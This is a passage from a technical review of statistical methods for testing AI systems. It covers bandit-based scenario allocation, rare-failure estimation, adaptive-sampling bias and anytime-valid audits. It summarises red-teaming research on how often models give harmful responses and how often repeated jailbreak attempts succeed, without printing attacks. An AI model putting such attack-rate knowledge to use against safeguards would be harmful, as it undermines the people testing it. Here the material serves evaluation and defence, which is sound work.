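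The possible gain in this study would have been smaller, though. Only 46 of the 70 scenarios ever failed, so in 50 runs even an evaluator with perfect foresight could have found just over twice as many failing scenarios as uniform sampling did.

Repeating a failed scenario still has some value. A second failure makes it less likely that the first was a judging error, and a few more runs give a rough failure rate. The evaluator could reward each repeated failure less than the one before, or stop running a scenario after its third failure. The number of distinct scenarios that fail is also only a rough guide to the number of distinct causes, because the agent may fail ten scenarios by misunderstanding one refund rule, or fail one scenario for several unrelated reasons.

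### Rewards for new behaviour in software testing

Software testers face the same problem in fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to find bugs. A scheduler decides which input to alter next, and researchers have treated this as a bandit problem since 2013. Luo, Herrera and colleagues used Thompson sampling to make this choice in *Make out like a (Multi-Armed) Bandit* (2023). Their scheduler earns a reward only when an altered input makes the program do something new, such as run a part of its code for the first time. If the input reaches only code that has run before, the result counts against those parts of the code.

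Even with this reward, they found that plain Thompson sampling would probably keep selecting the same few inputs, so they added a correction that favours rarely reached code. In tests on 35 programs, which used more than 35 years of processor time, one version of the scheduler did best on four of five measures of bug finding.

Standard bandit algorithms assume that each option's average reward stays the same, but when the reward is for new behaviour, it falls as an option's discoveries run out. *Fuzzing at Scale* (2024), which divides computing time among many programs, therefore gives less weight to older results. *MABFuzz* (2023), which tests computer processors, gives separate weights to behaviour that is new for one option and behaviour that no option has produced before. A safety evaluator could use similar weights to distinguish a failure that is new for one region from one that is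 new for the whole test.

### Estimating what is left to find

*Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice* (Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier, 2012) presents a bandit algorithm designed to find distinct items. Its motivating example is power grids, where operators have a few minutes to find as many dangerous faults as possible among more than 100,000 candidates. The algorithm chooses among several ways of generating candidates at random, and finding the same dangerous fault twice adds no reward.

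The Good-UCB algorithm estimates the chance that the next run of an option will find a new dangerous item. It uses a method from I. J. Good and Alan Turing, which divides the number of dangerous items seen exactly once by the number of runs. If many items have appeared only once, there are probably others that haven't appeared yet.

For example, suppose region A has failed in 10 of 20 runs, from two causes seen five times each. Region B has failed in only 4 of 20 runs, each time from a different cause. A standard bandit would favour A because its failure rate is 50%, compared with 20% for B. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next run reveals a new cause is zero for A and 20% for B, so Good-UCB would choose B.

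Bubeck and colleagues also compared the best possible strategy with uniform sampling. They assumed that regions don't share any items and that each region has the same number of equally likely items. Let *q<sub>i</sub>* be the share of region *i*'s items that are dangerous, and suppose the evaluator wants the undiscovered dangerous items to make up no more than a share *λ* of any region. With *K* regions and very many items, the number of runs is proportional to:

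- the sum of ln(*q<sub>i</sub>*/*λ*), over all regions where *q<sub>i</sub>* is above *λ*, for the best strategy
- *K* × ln(*q*<sub>max</sub>/*λ*) for uniform sampling, where *q*<sub>max</sub> is the highest share in any region

If 20% of the items are dangerous in one of ten regions and 2% in each of the others, uniform sampling needs about 3.2 times as many runs as the best strategy to bring the share of undiscovered dangerous items below 1% in every region. If all ten regions have the same share of dangerous items, uniform sampling is just as good as the best strategy. Good-UCB comes close to the best strategy as the number of items grows.

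Good-UCB also recovers from early mistakes better than an ordinary bandit algorithm does, because the dangerous items it misses while sampling a poor region can still be found later. In an ordinary bandit problem, a gambler who plays a poor machine permanently loses the money they could have won on a better one.

The algorithm may need many more runs than a typical safety test allows. Like UCB1, it adds a bonus for uncertainty, in this case to each region's Good–Turing estimate. With the constant from Bubeck and colleagues' proof, the bonus would be about 3.2 for a region that had received 10 of the first 100 runs. The estimate can't exceed 1, so the algorithm would divide its runs almost evenly for a long time. A smaller constant would make it adapt sooner, but the proof's guarantee would no longer apply. The evaluator must also tell whether two failures have the same cause, which is harder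 for an agent's transcript than for a fault in a power grid.

### Counting distinct failing tasks

Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor (2026), in *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation*, counted the distinct tasks that agents failed, including on τ-bench's airline tasks. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, failed 32 airline tasks when each was run once. Two runs per task raised the count to 37 and four raised it to 40, but six did not raise it further.

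Their method, DIVERT, varies what the simulated customer says. It isn't a bandit algorithm, and it takes earlier conversations in turn instead of favouring those that failed. For each one, a language model picks the customer message that, if replaced, would probably change the agent's behaviour most. The model writes three alternatives that keep the customer's original goal, and DIVERT chooses the one least similar to the original message. It then restores the saved state of the conversation just before that message and continues from there, which avoids repeating the earlier turns.

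With two full runs and four of these continuations per task, DIVERT used about 1.0 million tokens and found failures in 43 airline tasks. Six full runs per task used about 1.1 million tokens and found failures in 40.

Another of their experiments shows that a method can find more failures per token but fewer failing tasks. They compared 12 full runs per task with 8 full runs plus 4 continuations, averaging the results over airline, retail and telecom tasks.

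| Method | Failures per 100,000 tokens | Distinct failing tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full runs only | 13.6 | 78 |
| Continuations with an ordinary customer message | 15.1 | 75 |
| Continuations with a new, more challenging message | 15.8 | 80 |
| Continuations with the least similar of three new messages | 16.2 | 81 |

Restarting from the middle of a conversation reduced the number of tokens needed to find each failure, but the failures came from fewer tasks than in full runs. DIVERT found more failing tasks than full runs did only when it also changed what the customer said. The final version found 19% more failures per token than full runs did, but only 4% more failing tasks.

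The altered messages also change what the test measures, because DIVERT prompts the language model to challenge the agent. A failure with a more difficult customer can reveal a real weakness, but it is weak evidence of how often the agent fails with ordinary ones. The simulated customer may also cause some failures by straying from the task. When Nakash and colleagues used a language model to check whether the messages fit each task's purpose, 25% of the altered messages and 28% of the originals didn't. Before counting a new failing task as a discovery, an evaluator should check that the customer's requests fit the task's purpose.

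## Failures too rare for early runs to reveal

The search methods in the last section return to whatever has failed, so they need some failures to start from. In the airline study, more than 40% of uniformly chosen runs failed. A dangerous behaviour can be far rarer than that and still matter. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, note that ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a failure that occurs once in a million messages would happen about 2,500 times a day.

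### Why adaptation needs a signal

An adaptive rule can treat two regions differently only if their results differ or the evaluator knew of a difference beforehand. When failures are rare, the early results are usually the same. A region that fails 2% of the time will produce ten clean pilot runs 82% of the time, just as a region that never fails would. If the failure rate is one in 10,000, even a thousand runs will reveal a failure less than 10% of the time. After clean early runs, a rule that favors regions with observed failures sends the remaining runs elsewhere, so the evaluator is unlikely to discover the mistake.

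Suppose a test has ten regions and a budget of 1,000 runs. One region fails half the time, one fails 2% of the time and the other eight never fail. Uniform sampling gives each region 100 runs and has an 87% chance of producing at least one failure in the 2% region. That chance falls to 18% if the evaluator does ten pilot runs per region and uses the other 900 only on regions that have failed. Thompson sampling would still allow more runs in a region with no failures, but very few. If the worst region failed in five of its ten pilot runs, a region with ten clean runs would get at most 0.6% of the next runs.

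A thought experiment shows how general the problem is. Suppose that one of ten regions is dangerous, that each is equally likely to be the one, and that nothing distinguishes it until a run fails. Every result before then is clean, so the results can't guide the choice of the next run, and any rule amounts to a plan made in advance. If the plan puts *n<sub>h</sub>* runs in region *h*, and the dangerous region has failure rate *p*, the chance of missing it is the average, over all ten regions, of:

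(1 − *p*)<sup>*n<sub>h</sub>*</sup>

Each extra run in a region reduces the chance of missing a failure there by less than the run before, so the average chance across regions is smallest when every region has the same number of runs. Therefore, no allocation rule can beat uniform sampling on average before the first failure appears. With a 2% failure rate and 1,000 runs, uniform sampling misses the dangerous region 13% of the time. A plan that puts half the runs in one region and divides the rest equally among the others misses it 29% of the time.

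If the dangerous region fails only once in 10,000 runs, both plans miss it 99% of the time. Uniform sampling is then no worse than the alternatives, but the evaluator still needs many more runs or some information that arrives before the first failure.

### Severity, task features and near misses

Knowing which failures would be most harmful can justify an unequal allocation from the first run. Suppose that any of the ten regions could be the one with a 2% failure rate, but that a failure in region A would do ten times as much harm. Since 114 clean runs reduce the chance of missing a 2% failure rate by a factor of ten, region A should get about 114 more runs than each of the others, or about 203 runs for A and 89 for each other region. If the failures are in A, the chance of missing them falls from 13% under an equal split to under 2%. If they are in another region, it rises to 17%. This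 plan minimises the expected harm from a missed region only if the evaluator has judged the severities correctly and has no reason to think that A is safer than the rest.

Task features, such as whether a task involves a payment, can help in a similar way if the evaluator has reason to link them to failures. A link drawn from earlier tests may not hold for a new kind of misbehaviour.

Graded scores can help direct the budget even when no run has failed. Suppose a judge rates harm from 0 to 100 and counts anything above 90 as a failure. If two regions each have ten clean runs, but one has scores around 70 and the other around 5, the first deserves more attention. A pass/fail judge would hide this difference.

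Using near misses to allocate runs assumes that runs get gradually closer to failure before they fail. That might be true of an agent that takes more and more liberties with its permissions, but not of a model that behaves normally until it sees a particular cue, because its scores would be low right up to the first failure. Near misses could even mislead the evaluator if a region with many rude but harmless responses drew runs away from one with rare, serious failures.

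### Importance sampling

An evaluator can also deliberately make failures more common, then correct the estimate to account for this. Most such methods for language models are recent. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) describe the field as still in its infancy.

Angell and colleagues, whose repeated sampling found harmful responses to most requests for some models, developed a cheaper way to estimate how often each request produces one. They alter the tested model by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity, which makes harmful responses more likely. They then collect responses from the altered model and reweight them, much as active testing reweights cases. If the tested model would write response *x* with probability *p*(*x*), and the altered model with probability *q*(*x*), each harmful response counts as:

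*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)

Suppose the tested model responds harmfully once in 10,000 runs and the altered model once in five, and that each harmful response is 2,000 times as likely from the altered model. In 500 runs, the altered model would produce about 100 harmful responses. Each counts as 1/2,000 of a failure, so they total 0.05 failures, or one per 10,000 runs, which is the tested model's rate. If the tested model itself were run 500 times, there would be about a 95% chance of seeing no harmful response.

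In experiments on small open-weight models, these estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times as many runs. The estimates could also depend heavily on wording. Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about one in a million of responding harmfully to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but the estimate was 19% for the most harmful of 25 paraphrases. A precise estimate for one prompt may therefore be a poor guide to the risk from other prompts with the same meaning.

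The method assumes that the altered model can fail in all the ways the tested model can. If the altered model almost never produces one kind of failure, the sample will probably contain none, and the estimate will be too low. If one does appear, its weight may be very large. Angell and colleagues reduce this risk by mixing the two models' probabilities at every token. If the tested model makes up a share *α* of the mixture, the weight from one token can't exceed 1/*α*. But a response's weight is the product of its tokens' weights, so a long response can still have a very large one. The method also requires access to the model's parameters, which outside evaluators often don't have.

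Importance sampling can also search over prompts. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested ways to estimate how often random inputs would make very small models produce a particular token. The true probabilities, measured with over 4 billion runs, were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method had a budget of about 65,000 runs. Importance sampling did better overall than methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activity, and both did better than ordinary sampling.

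For the rarest outputs, however, the search often found no input that produced them. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that the estimate is then exactly zero. A zero could mean that the failure is impossible or that the search missed the inputs that cause it.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting breaks a rare failure into a series of more common steps. If *L*<sub>1</sub>, *L*<sub>2</sub> and so on up to *L<sub>k</sub>* are increasing levels of severity, and the last one is failure, then:

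P(failure) = P(*L*<sub>1</sub>) × P(*L*<sub>2</sub> given *L*<sub>1</sub>) × … × P(*L<sub>k</sub>* given *L*<sub>*k*−1</sub>)

A failure that requires six steps, each with a 10% probability, has a probability of one in a million, but the evaluator only has to estimate probabilities of about 10%.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use this approach to find prompts that make a model write extremely long or repetitive responses. It works roughly as follows:

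1. Draw a set of random prompts, run the model on each, and score how severe each response is.
2. Keep the prompts with the highest scores, such as the top 10%, and set the first level at the lowest score among them.
3. Make small random changes to these prompts to create a new full set, rejecting any change that takes the score below the current level.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until enough responses reach the target severity.

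Suppose the evaluator uses sets of 100 prompts and keeps the top 10% each time. After three levels, 30 of the 100 prompts reach the target. The estimated probability of failure is 0.1³ × 0.3, or 0.03%, from about 400 runs. With that probability, 400 runs of ordinary sampling would produce no failures about 89% of the time.

Eshra and colleagues tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and sometimes needed as few as 200 runs. The method needs only the model's responses, not its weights. But the probabilities apply to the method's own artificial mix of prompts, and the researchers warn against reading them as failure rates in real use. Response length suits the method unusually well because it rises in small steps. If dangerous prompts have nothing in common with prompts that score slightly above average, the search will move towards the wrong prompts.

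Liu and colleagues apply the same idea within a single response. Their method generates many responses to one prompt in parallel, pausing at intervals to group the unfinished ones by how likely they seem to end in failure. It then copies responses in small groups that seem likely to fail and drops some from large groups that seem harmless, adjusting the responses' weights so that each group's total weight stays the same.

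For example, suppose that 2 of 100 unfinished responses look dangerous. The method might continue with 50 copies drawn from those two and 50 of the other 98. The 50 copies share a weight of 2%, because they come from 2% of the original responses, so each counts as 0.04%. If ten of them end in failure and none of the others do, the estimated failure rate is 0.4%.

This estimate is unbiased however the method groups the responses, but a poor grouping makes it less precise. A failure from the harmless-looking group would add nearly 2 percentage points to the estimate, about twice as much as one failure in 100 ordinary runs. Liu and colleagues use the model's internal activity as the signal because other research suggests that it can predict, after only a few tokens, whether a response will be unsafe. They prove that the estimate becomes precise as the number of responses grows, as long as every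 group that contains responses keeps a share of the budget.

### Extrapolating from the tail

Some methods estimate the probability of a failure without finding one. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that scrambles its input into a cryptographic hash, a code designed to be impossible to reverse. No practical search could find an input that produces a given code, but treating the output as random makes the code's probability easy to estimate.

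Their best extrapolation method splits the model's internal activity on each input into two parts, then recombines parts from different inputs. A sample of 65,000 inputs gives over 4 billion combinations, some of which may produce the rare output. The method assumes that the two parts are independent. Parulekar and Liu found that it tends to overestimate rare probabilities, probably because this assumption is false. But when they penalised underestimates heavily, it did better than their own, less biased method, which applies multilevel splitting to internal activity.

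Jones and colleagues extrapolate from a small set of requests to a much larger one. They first estimate each request's probability of producing a harmful output. In most of their experiments, they use the model's token probabilities to calculate how likely it is to write one particular harmful sentence. This works even if the model never writes the sentence during the test.

They then fit a line to the ten highest-risk requests. The vertical axis is the logarithm of the share of requests with at least a given risk *p*, and the horizontal axis is −log(−log *p*). If the points lie on a line, each tenfold increase in the number of requests shrinks the exponent of the highest expected risk by a constant factor. For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, the top 1% have a risk of at least 10<sup>−9</sup> and the top 0.1% at least 10<sup>−6</sup>. The exponent shrinks by a third, from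 −9 to −6, so the highest risk should be about 10<sup>−4</sup> among 10,000 requests and about 10<sup>−2.7</sup>, or one in 460, among 100,000.

In tests on four Claude models, Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the requests, were too low 72% of the time.

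They also used the forecasts to allocate a budget. An evaluator could generate many attacks with a cheap model or fewer with a better, more expensive one. Forecasts based on small trials of both options identified the better choice 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was more often better. When the two options' results differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

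Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, extrapolate the number of attempts instead. From *n* attempts per request, they estimate what share of harmful requests would succeed at least once if an attacker tried each one *N* times. They assume that the requests' success rates follow a Beta distribution, which they fit to the results of the *n* attempts. As attempts increase from *n* to *N*, the share of requests that have never succeeded is multiplied by about (*n*/*N*)<sup>*α*</sup>, where *α* is the distribution's first parameter. If 40% of requests haven't succeeded after 100 attempts each and *α* is 0.3, about 20% should still not have succeeded after 1,000.

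Requests that succeeded once or twice in 100 attempts suggest how many others have a success rate below 1%. A simpler estimate, which assumes that a request with no successes in 100 attempts can never succeed, was off by 12.0 percentage points on average when predicting results after 1,000 attempts. Fitting a distribution of success rates across requests reduced the average error to 1.7 points, across three attacks on two models. The error was larger when the number of attempts varied between requests, as it would under adaptive allocation.

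Both forecasts assume that future requests come from the same source as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users or attackers change their behaviour. The forecasts also assume that the tail continues in the same pattern, so they would miss a separate group of very dangerous requests that were too rare to appear in the test.

### The price of an exploration floor

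When no early signal is available, the evaluator can still reduce the chance of missing a rare failure by setting an exploration floor, a minimum share of the runs that every region gets regardless of earlier results. The table uses the earlier example of ten regions and 1,000 runs, where one region fails half the time and another fails 2% of the time. All the runs above the floor go to the region that fails half the time.

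| Minimum runs per region | Runs in the worst region | Standard error of its failure rate | Chance of seeing the 2% region fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 910 | 1.7 points | 18% |
| 25 | 775 | 1.8 points | 40% |
| 50 | 550 | 2.1 points | 64% |
| 100 (uniform) | 100 | 5.0 points | 87% |

Raising the floor from 10 runs to 50 more than triples the chance of discovering the second failing region. It reduces precision in the worst region by only 0.4 points, because the last few hundred runs there add little. An evaluator who wants to collect failures loses more, since the expected number from the worst region falls from 455 to 275.

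The floor has to be high enough to detect the failure rates that matter. With 100 runs in each region, the evaluator has at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure only where the failure rate is about 3% or more. For a rate of one in 10,000, the chance is 1%, so a floor helps very little without more runs or a better signal. A small floor spread over many cases can also give each case almost no runs. The epsilon-greedy policies in the airline study chose 10% of their runs at random, so only about five of the first 50 runs were spread at random over 70 scenarios.

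### Failure types that no run has shown

The Good–Turing method, which Good-UCB uses to choose between regions, also estimates the chance that the next run in a whole test will show a new failure type. If five types have each appeared exactly once in 200 runs, that chance is about 5/200, or 2.5%. This is because any of the 200 runs could equally well have come last, and the last run would have shown a new type only if its type appeared in no other run, which is true of five of the 200.

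The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces the method to wartime work on the Enigma cipher and uses it to measure the risk that remains when software testing has found no vulnerability. The tester counts types of program behaviour instead of types of failure. If any failure would also be a new type of behaviour, the chance of seeing a new type is an upper bound on the chance of a first failure. A safety evaluator could count an agent's strategies in the same way, but the bound would not hold if a failure looked like an ordinary strategy.

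Reordering the runs makes sense only if they all came from the same mix of cases, and adaptive sampling changes that mix. Suppose the first 100 runs cover ten regions equally. Five failure types appear once each, and a sixth appears several times in one region. The five types seen once give an estimate of 5% for the chance that the next run reveals a new type. If the evaluator then spends another 100 runs on the sixth type's region and finds only that type again, the estimate falls to 2.5%, although the extra runs provide no information about the other nine regions.

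Fuzzing has a further problem, because many fuzzers keep the inputs that reached new code and alter them again. This brings the search closer to the remaining bugs and raises the chance of finding a particular bug over time. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this adaptive bias. They found that estimators designed for non-adaptive fuzzing substantially understate the remaining risk. An engineer who stops when such an estimate falls below an acceptable level might need to test for orders of magnitude longer before the actual risk is that low. They also developed estimators that account for the bias. According to *STADS* (2018), which treats software testing as a search for new species, the bias shrinks as discoveries slow down.

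Red teaming that builds new attacks from near misses could have the same bias. A long stretch without a new type of failure would then be weak evidence of what the search might find next. An exploration floor is a partial remedy. If the evaluator fixes the floor's runs in advance and chooses their cases at random, the Good–Turing estimate works when applied to those runs alone. With 50 runs in each of ten regions, it would estimate the chance that one more run from an equal mix of the regions shows a type of failure not seen in the 500, but it would not estimate what a determined attacker could find.

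## What can be concluded from adaptively chosen tests

Fixing an exploration floor in advance gives the evaluator some runs that earlier results did not influence. But earlier results determine how most of the runs in an adaptive test are allocated, and failure rates calculated from those runs can be wrong even if the judge scores every run correctly.

### Regions abandoned too early

Suppose each run in a region has a 20% chance of failing. The evaluator does five runs, abandons the region if none fail, and otherwise does 45 more. The report gives the share of runs in the region that failed.

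All five opening runs are clean with probability 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or 32.8%, and the reported rate is then 0%. In the other 67.2% of tests, the evaluator divides the number of failures by 50. The opening runs produce one failure on average, all of it from tests that continue. The 45 later runs produce nine failures on average, but only when the test continues. The average reported rate is therefore:

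(1 + 0.672 × 9)/50 = 14.1%

Under this rule, an evaluator who happens to see too few failures in the opening runs may stop and keep the low estimate, but one who sees too many does 45 more runs, which dilute the error. Tests that continue report 21.0% on average, which is slightly too high, but not by enough to offset the tests that stop and report zero.

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved that observed rates are biased downward when the rule for choosing what to test next meets two general conditions. First, a higher observed rate in a region must never make the rule less likely to choose that region, other things being equal. Second, when the rule doesn't choose a region, that region's results must not affect which of the others it chooses. Common bandit algorithms, including epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling, meet both conditions.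 A search that favours failing regions will therefore tend to understate every region's failure rate, including the worst region's.

Even three runs can produce the bias. Suppose two regions each fail half the time. The evaluator runs each once, then gives the third run to the region with the higher observed rate, choosing the first region if they tie. Nie and colleagues' formula gives an average observed rate of 43.75% for each region, instead of 50%. In their longer simulations, the bias for the option with the highest average soon disappeared under an algorithm with confidence bounds, but persisted under the greedy rule, which can permanently stop choosing that option.

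Combining the results of many regions doesn't solve the problem. The evaluator in the first example averages 35.3 runs and 7.05 failures per region, which is 20%. If every region had that failure rate, total failures divided by total runs would approach the true rate as the number of regions grew. But suppose half the regions fail 20% of the time and half fail 2% of the time, for a true average of 11%. Averaging the regions' reported rates gives 7.2%. Dividing total failures by total runs gives 16.2%, because the worse regions get nearly four times as many runs.

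### Correcting the estimate

Nie and colleagues compare two corrections. One is to hold out some data and not use them to choose runs. In the example, the evaluator could use the five opening runs only to decide whether to continue, and the 45 later runs only to estimate the rate. This gives an unbiased estimate for regions where testing continues, but no estimate for abandoned ones.

The other correction, conditional maximum likelihood, estimates the failure rate as the value that makes the results most likely, given the choices the rule made. If the region has ten failures in 50 runs, the plain estimate is 20%. The corrected estimate is 19.0%, because a region gets 50 runs only if at least one of the first five fails. This correction doesn't help with an abandoned region either. Abandonment already implies that all five runs were clean, so once the evaluator conditions on abandonment, the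 results contain no further information about the failure rate.

An accurate report would give an abandoned region an interval for its failure rate instead of a rate of 0%. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) shows that a confidence sequence for each region stays valid if the evaluator chooses the next region using only past results. With the simple confidence sequence from the section on stopping rules, five clean runs give a 95% interval from 0% to 62%. To have a 95% probability that the intervals for ten regions are all correct, the evaluator must extend this one to 76%.

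The bias matters less in regions with many runs, so it remains a concern in regions abandoned after only a few. *On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits* (2019) gives conditions under which the observed average approaches the true one as data accumulate, even when the results influence sampling, stopping and the choice of what to report.

### When the bias goes up

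Nie and colleagues' result applies when the region is named in advance and the total number of runs is fixed. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, warn that the result could falsely reassure practitioners, because two other practices push the estimate upwards.

Stopping when the results look striking can bias the estimated failure rate. Suppose an evaluator runs tests in a region until the first failure and reports one failure divided by the number of runs. If tests in that region fail 20% of the time, the reported rate averages about 40%, because a failure on the first run gives 100% and a first failure on the second run gives 50%.

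Choosing what to report after seeing the results also introduces bias, even when sampling is uniform. If ten regions all fail 20% of the time and each gets ten runs, the region with the most failures will have an observed failure rate of about 41% on average. Shin and colleagues show that when an evaluator adaptively decides what to sample, when to stop and which result to report, the combined bias can be positive or negative.

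The winner's curse is the error that comes from choosing the most extreme result. *Valuing Winners* (2026) points out that the term covers several different quantities. Suppose a report estimates a 41% failure rate for a region whose true rate is 20%, while the worst region's true rate is 30%. The estimate is 21 points too high for the chosen region, which matters to a developer who wants to know how much a fix will help. As an estimate of the worst region's rate, it is 11 points too high. The evaluator also has a regret of 10 points from choosing the wrong region.

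Fresh runs remove the selection bias in the estimate for the chosen region. An evaluator who picks the region with the highest observed failure rate out of ten can run 20 more tests there and report the failure rate from those 20 alone. These tests don't show whether another region is worse.

### Choosing the best prompt

The winner's curse also affects developers who try many versions of a system and report the best one. If a developer tests 20 sets of instructions on the same harmful requests and releases the version with the fewest failures, its measured failure rate will probably be lower than its true rate. If a red team reports the most successful of 20 attack templates, the measured success rate will probably be too high.

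Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, measured a version of this problem on maths and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of capability. They used two methods to search for better prompts for eleven open-weight models, with four search budgets. Each search produced a shortlist of prompts, which they compared on a separate pool of questions. Picking the best prompt on this pool and reporting its score on the same questions gave a result 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points above a reference score, depending on the subject and search method.

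Their alternative, SIREN, works as follows:

1. Freeze the shortlist when the search ends.
2. Split the question pool at random into two halves.
3. Use the scores on one half to give each prompt a weight, higher for better scores.
4. Calculate the weighted average score on the other half.
5. Repeat with new splits, ten in these experiments, and average the results.

SIREN's average error was between −0.20 and +0.08 points. But the reference score weights prompts the same way SIREN does, while the other method reports a single winning prompt. With the weights in these experiments, a prompt that scored five points higher got only about 5% more weight, so the reference was close to the shortlist's average score. Part of the winner's advantage over the reference could therefore be real. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the gap includes differences between reporting rules.

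A fairer comparison is with a rule that picks a single winner on half the questions and scores it on the other half, averaged over ten splits. The winner chosen and tested on the same questions scored 0.7 to 0.9 points higher. The difference is small, but it could matter to a developer claiming a failure rate below 1%.

SIREN's weights make its confidence intervals more reliable when several prompts are nearly tied. In a simulation, its 95% intervals contained the true value 89.8% of the time with a single winner and 93.7 to 96.0% of the time with weights. The guarantee applies only after the shortlist is frozen, so it doesn't cover what would happen if the developer repeated the whole search.

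### Two hypotheses for an adaptive audit

Sometimes an evaluator doesn't need a failure rate, only an answer to whether a failing region exists. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, developed tests for an auditor who chooses each region after seeing earlier results and can stop at any time. They set up two null hypotheses, which are claims that a test tries to reject:

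- The model's null is that no failing region exists. Every region that makes up at least a stated share of the inputs, such as 5%, passes at least as often as required.
- The auditor's null is that the auditor's strategy will find a failing region within a stated budget of runs, and will choose only failing regions from then on.

Rejecting the model's null means that the system has a failing region, while rejecting the auditor's null means that it has passed this particular audit. The two nulls can't both be true, so running both tests at the 5% level keeps the chance of rejecting a true null at 5% or less. An audit can also end with neither null rejected.

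### Betting that a failing region exists

Suppose the system must pass at least 90% of runs in every region, and the auditor bets that it passes only 70% in the regions they choose. The evidence against the null hypothesis that the system meets this requirement starts at 1. Each failure multiplies the evidence by 0.3/0.1, or 3, because a failure is three times as likely at a 70% pass rate as at 90%. Each pass multiplies it by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. The auditor rejects the null hypothesis when the evidence reaches 20.

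The table follows an audit of three regions, with 14 runs and five failures.

| Region | Runs | Failures | Evidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund requests | 4 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Account access | 5 | 2 | 6.0 |
| Medical questions | 5 | 2 | 25.3 |

The auditor can multiply the results from different regions because the null hypothesis about the model covers all of them. As with Wald's likelihood ratio, the average multiplier is 1 in a region where the model passes exactly 90% of the time, and lower where it passes more often. Switching regions therefore gives the auditor no unfair advantage if the null is true. The evidence is an e-process, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 under the null is at most 5%.

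Five failures are enough if they come within 14 runs, four are enough within nine runs, and three within four runs. A test with exactly 14 planned runs and a single check at the end would need only four failures at the 5% level.

The auditor must choose the region before seeing the next result, and must then draw a case at random from it. Both conditions are easy to break. For example, an auditor who picks the hardest medical question they can think of has not sampled medical questions in general. If the auditor writes the cases or generates them with a language model, Zhou and colleagues recommend describing the result as a claim about the generated cases. The failing region might be much smaller in real use than in the audit.

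The result in the table shows that at least one of the three regions falls short, but there isn't enough evidence to say which one. To conclude that the failure rate on medical questions is too high, the auditor would need to test that region separately.

### Learning where to bet

An auditor may spend many runs looking in the wrong places. Twenty passes in a row reduce the evidence from 1 to 0.007, and later failures must make up that loss. Zhou and colleagues address this by splitting the initial stake among bets that begin at different runs. If the auditor divides one dollar equally among the first 50 runs, 20 passes leave about 7 cents in the bets already under way and 60 cents for bets that haven't started, compared with less than 1 cent in total for the single bet.

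The bet also works best when the assumed pass rate is close to the real one. The auditor can estimate the rate from earlier results and update it before each run, instead of always betting on 70%. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the adaptive auditor was most likely to detect a failing region when it combined these updates with several starting points.

### Why a pass takes longer

Suppose the audit budget is 40 runs, and two auditors make the same choices for the first 30. At run 31, one finds a failing region and stays there, while the other continues in safe regions. Their results up to run 30 have the same probabilities, so no test of those results can distinguish the two auditors. A test that often declared a pass at run 30 would do so just as often for the auditor about to find the failure. Zhou and colleagues prove that no anytime-valid test can overcome this limitation before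 the budget is spent.

The evidence for a pass therefore starts to accumulate at run 40, although the first 39 runs help the auditor decide where to look. Suppose the auditor now bets that the system passes 98% of the time in the chosen regions, against a required rate of 90%. Each pass multiplies the evidence by 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09, and each failure multiplies it by 0.02/0.10, or 0.2. With no failures, the evidence reaches 20 after 36 passes, at run 75.

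A larger budget makes the audit more demanding. Zhou and colleagues recommend a larger budget when failures would be especially harmful or failing regions are likely to be small. An evaluator who mainly wants to protect a typical user could set the budget to about the number of cases such a user would try.

### Why a pass may not certify the system

Passing the audit shows only that the auditor was not stuck in failing regions from run 40 onwards. If one of ten regions fails, an auditor who divides the runs evenly among them chooses a safe region nine times out of ten. This audit should pass under the paper's definition, despite the failing region.

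Zhou and colleagues prove that a system that passes is robust if the auditor's strategy always eventually reaches a failing region when one exists. Random sampling can meet this condition if the auditor uses the results to learn where failures occur. But the proof assumes that the budget grows without limit, so it doesn't guarantee that the strategy will find a failing region within 40 runs or any other fixed budget.

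The test and the safety claim therefore have different error rates. The 5% limit applies to wrongly concluding that the system has a failing region or wrongly concluding that the strategy would not have found one. It doesn't limit the chance that the system has a failing region and passes because the auditor searched badly.

### The GPQA experiment

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on GPQA, a set of 448 difficult multiple-choice science questions. They simulated whether a model answered each question correctly, which let them create failing regions with known accuracy. The required accuracy was 85%. Biology and physics always met it, while accuracy in chemistry varied with the education level of the question:

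| Version | Accuracy in chemistry |
|---|---|
| Large flaw | 25–40% |
| Medium flaw | 50–75% |
| Small flaw | 60–77% |
| No flaw | 92–96% |

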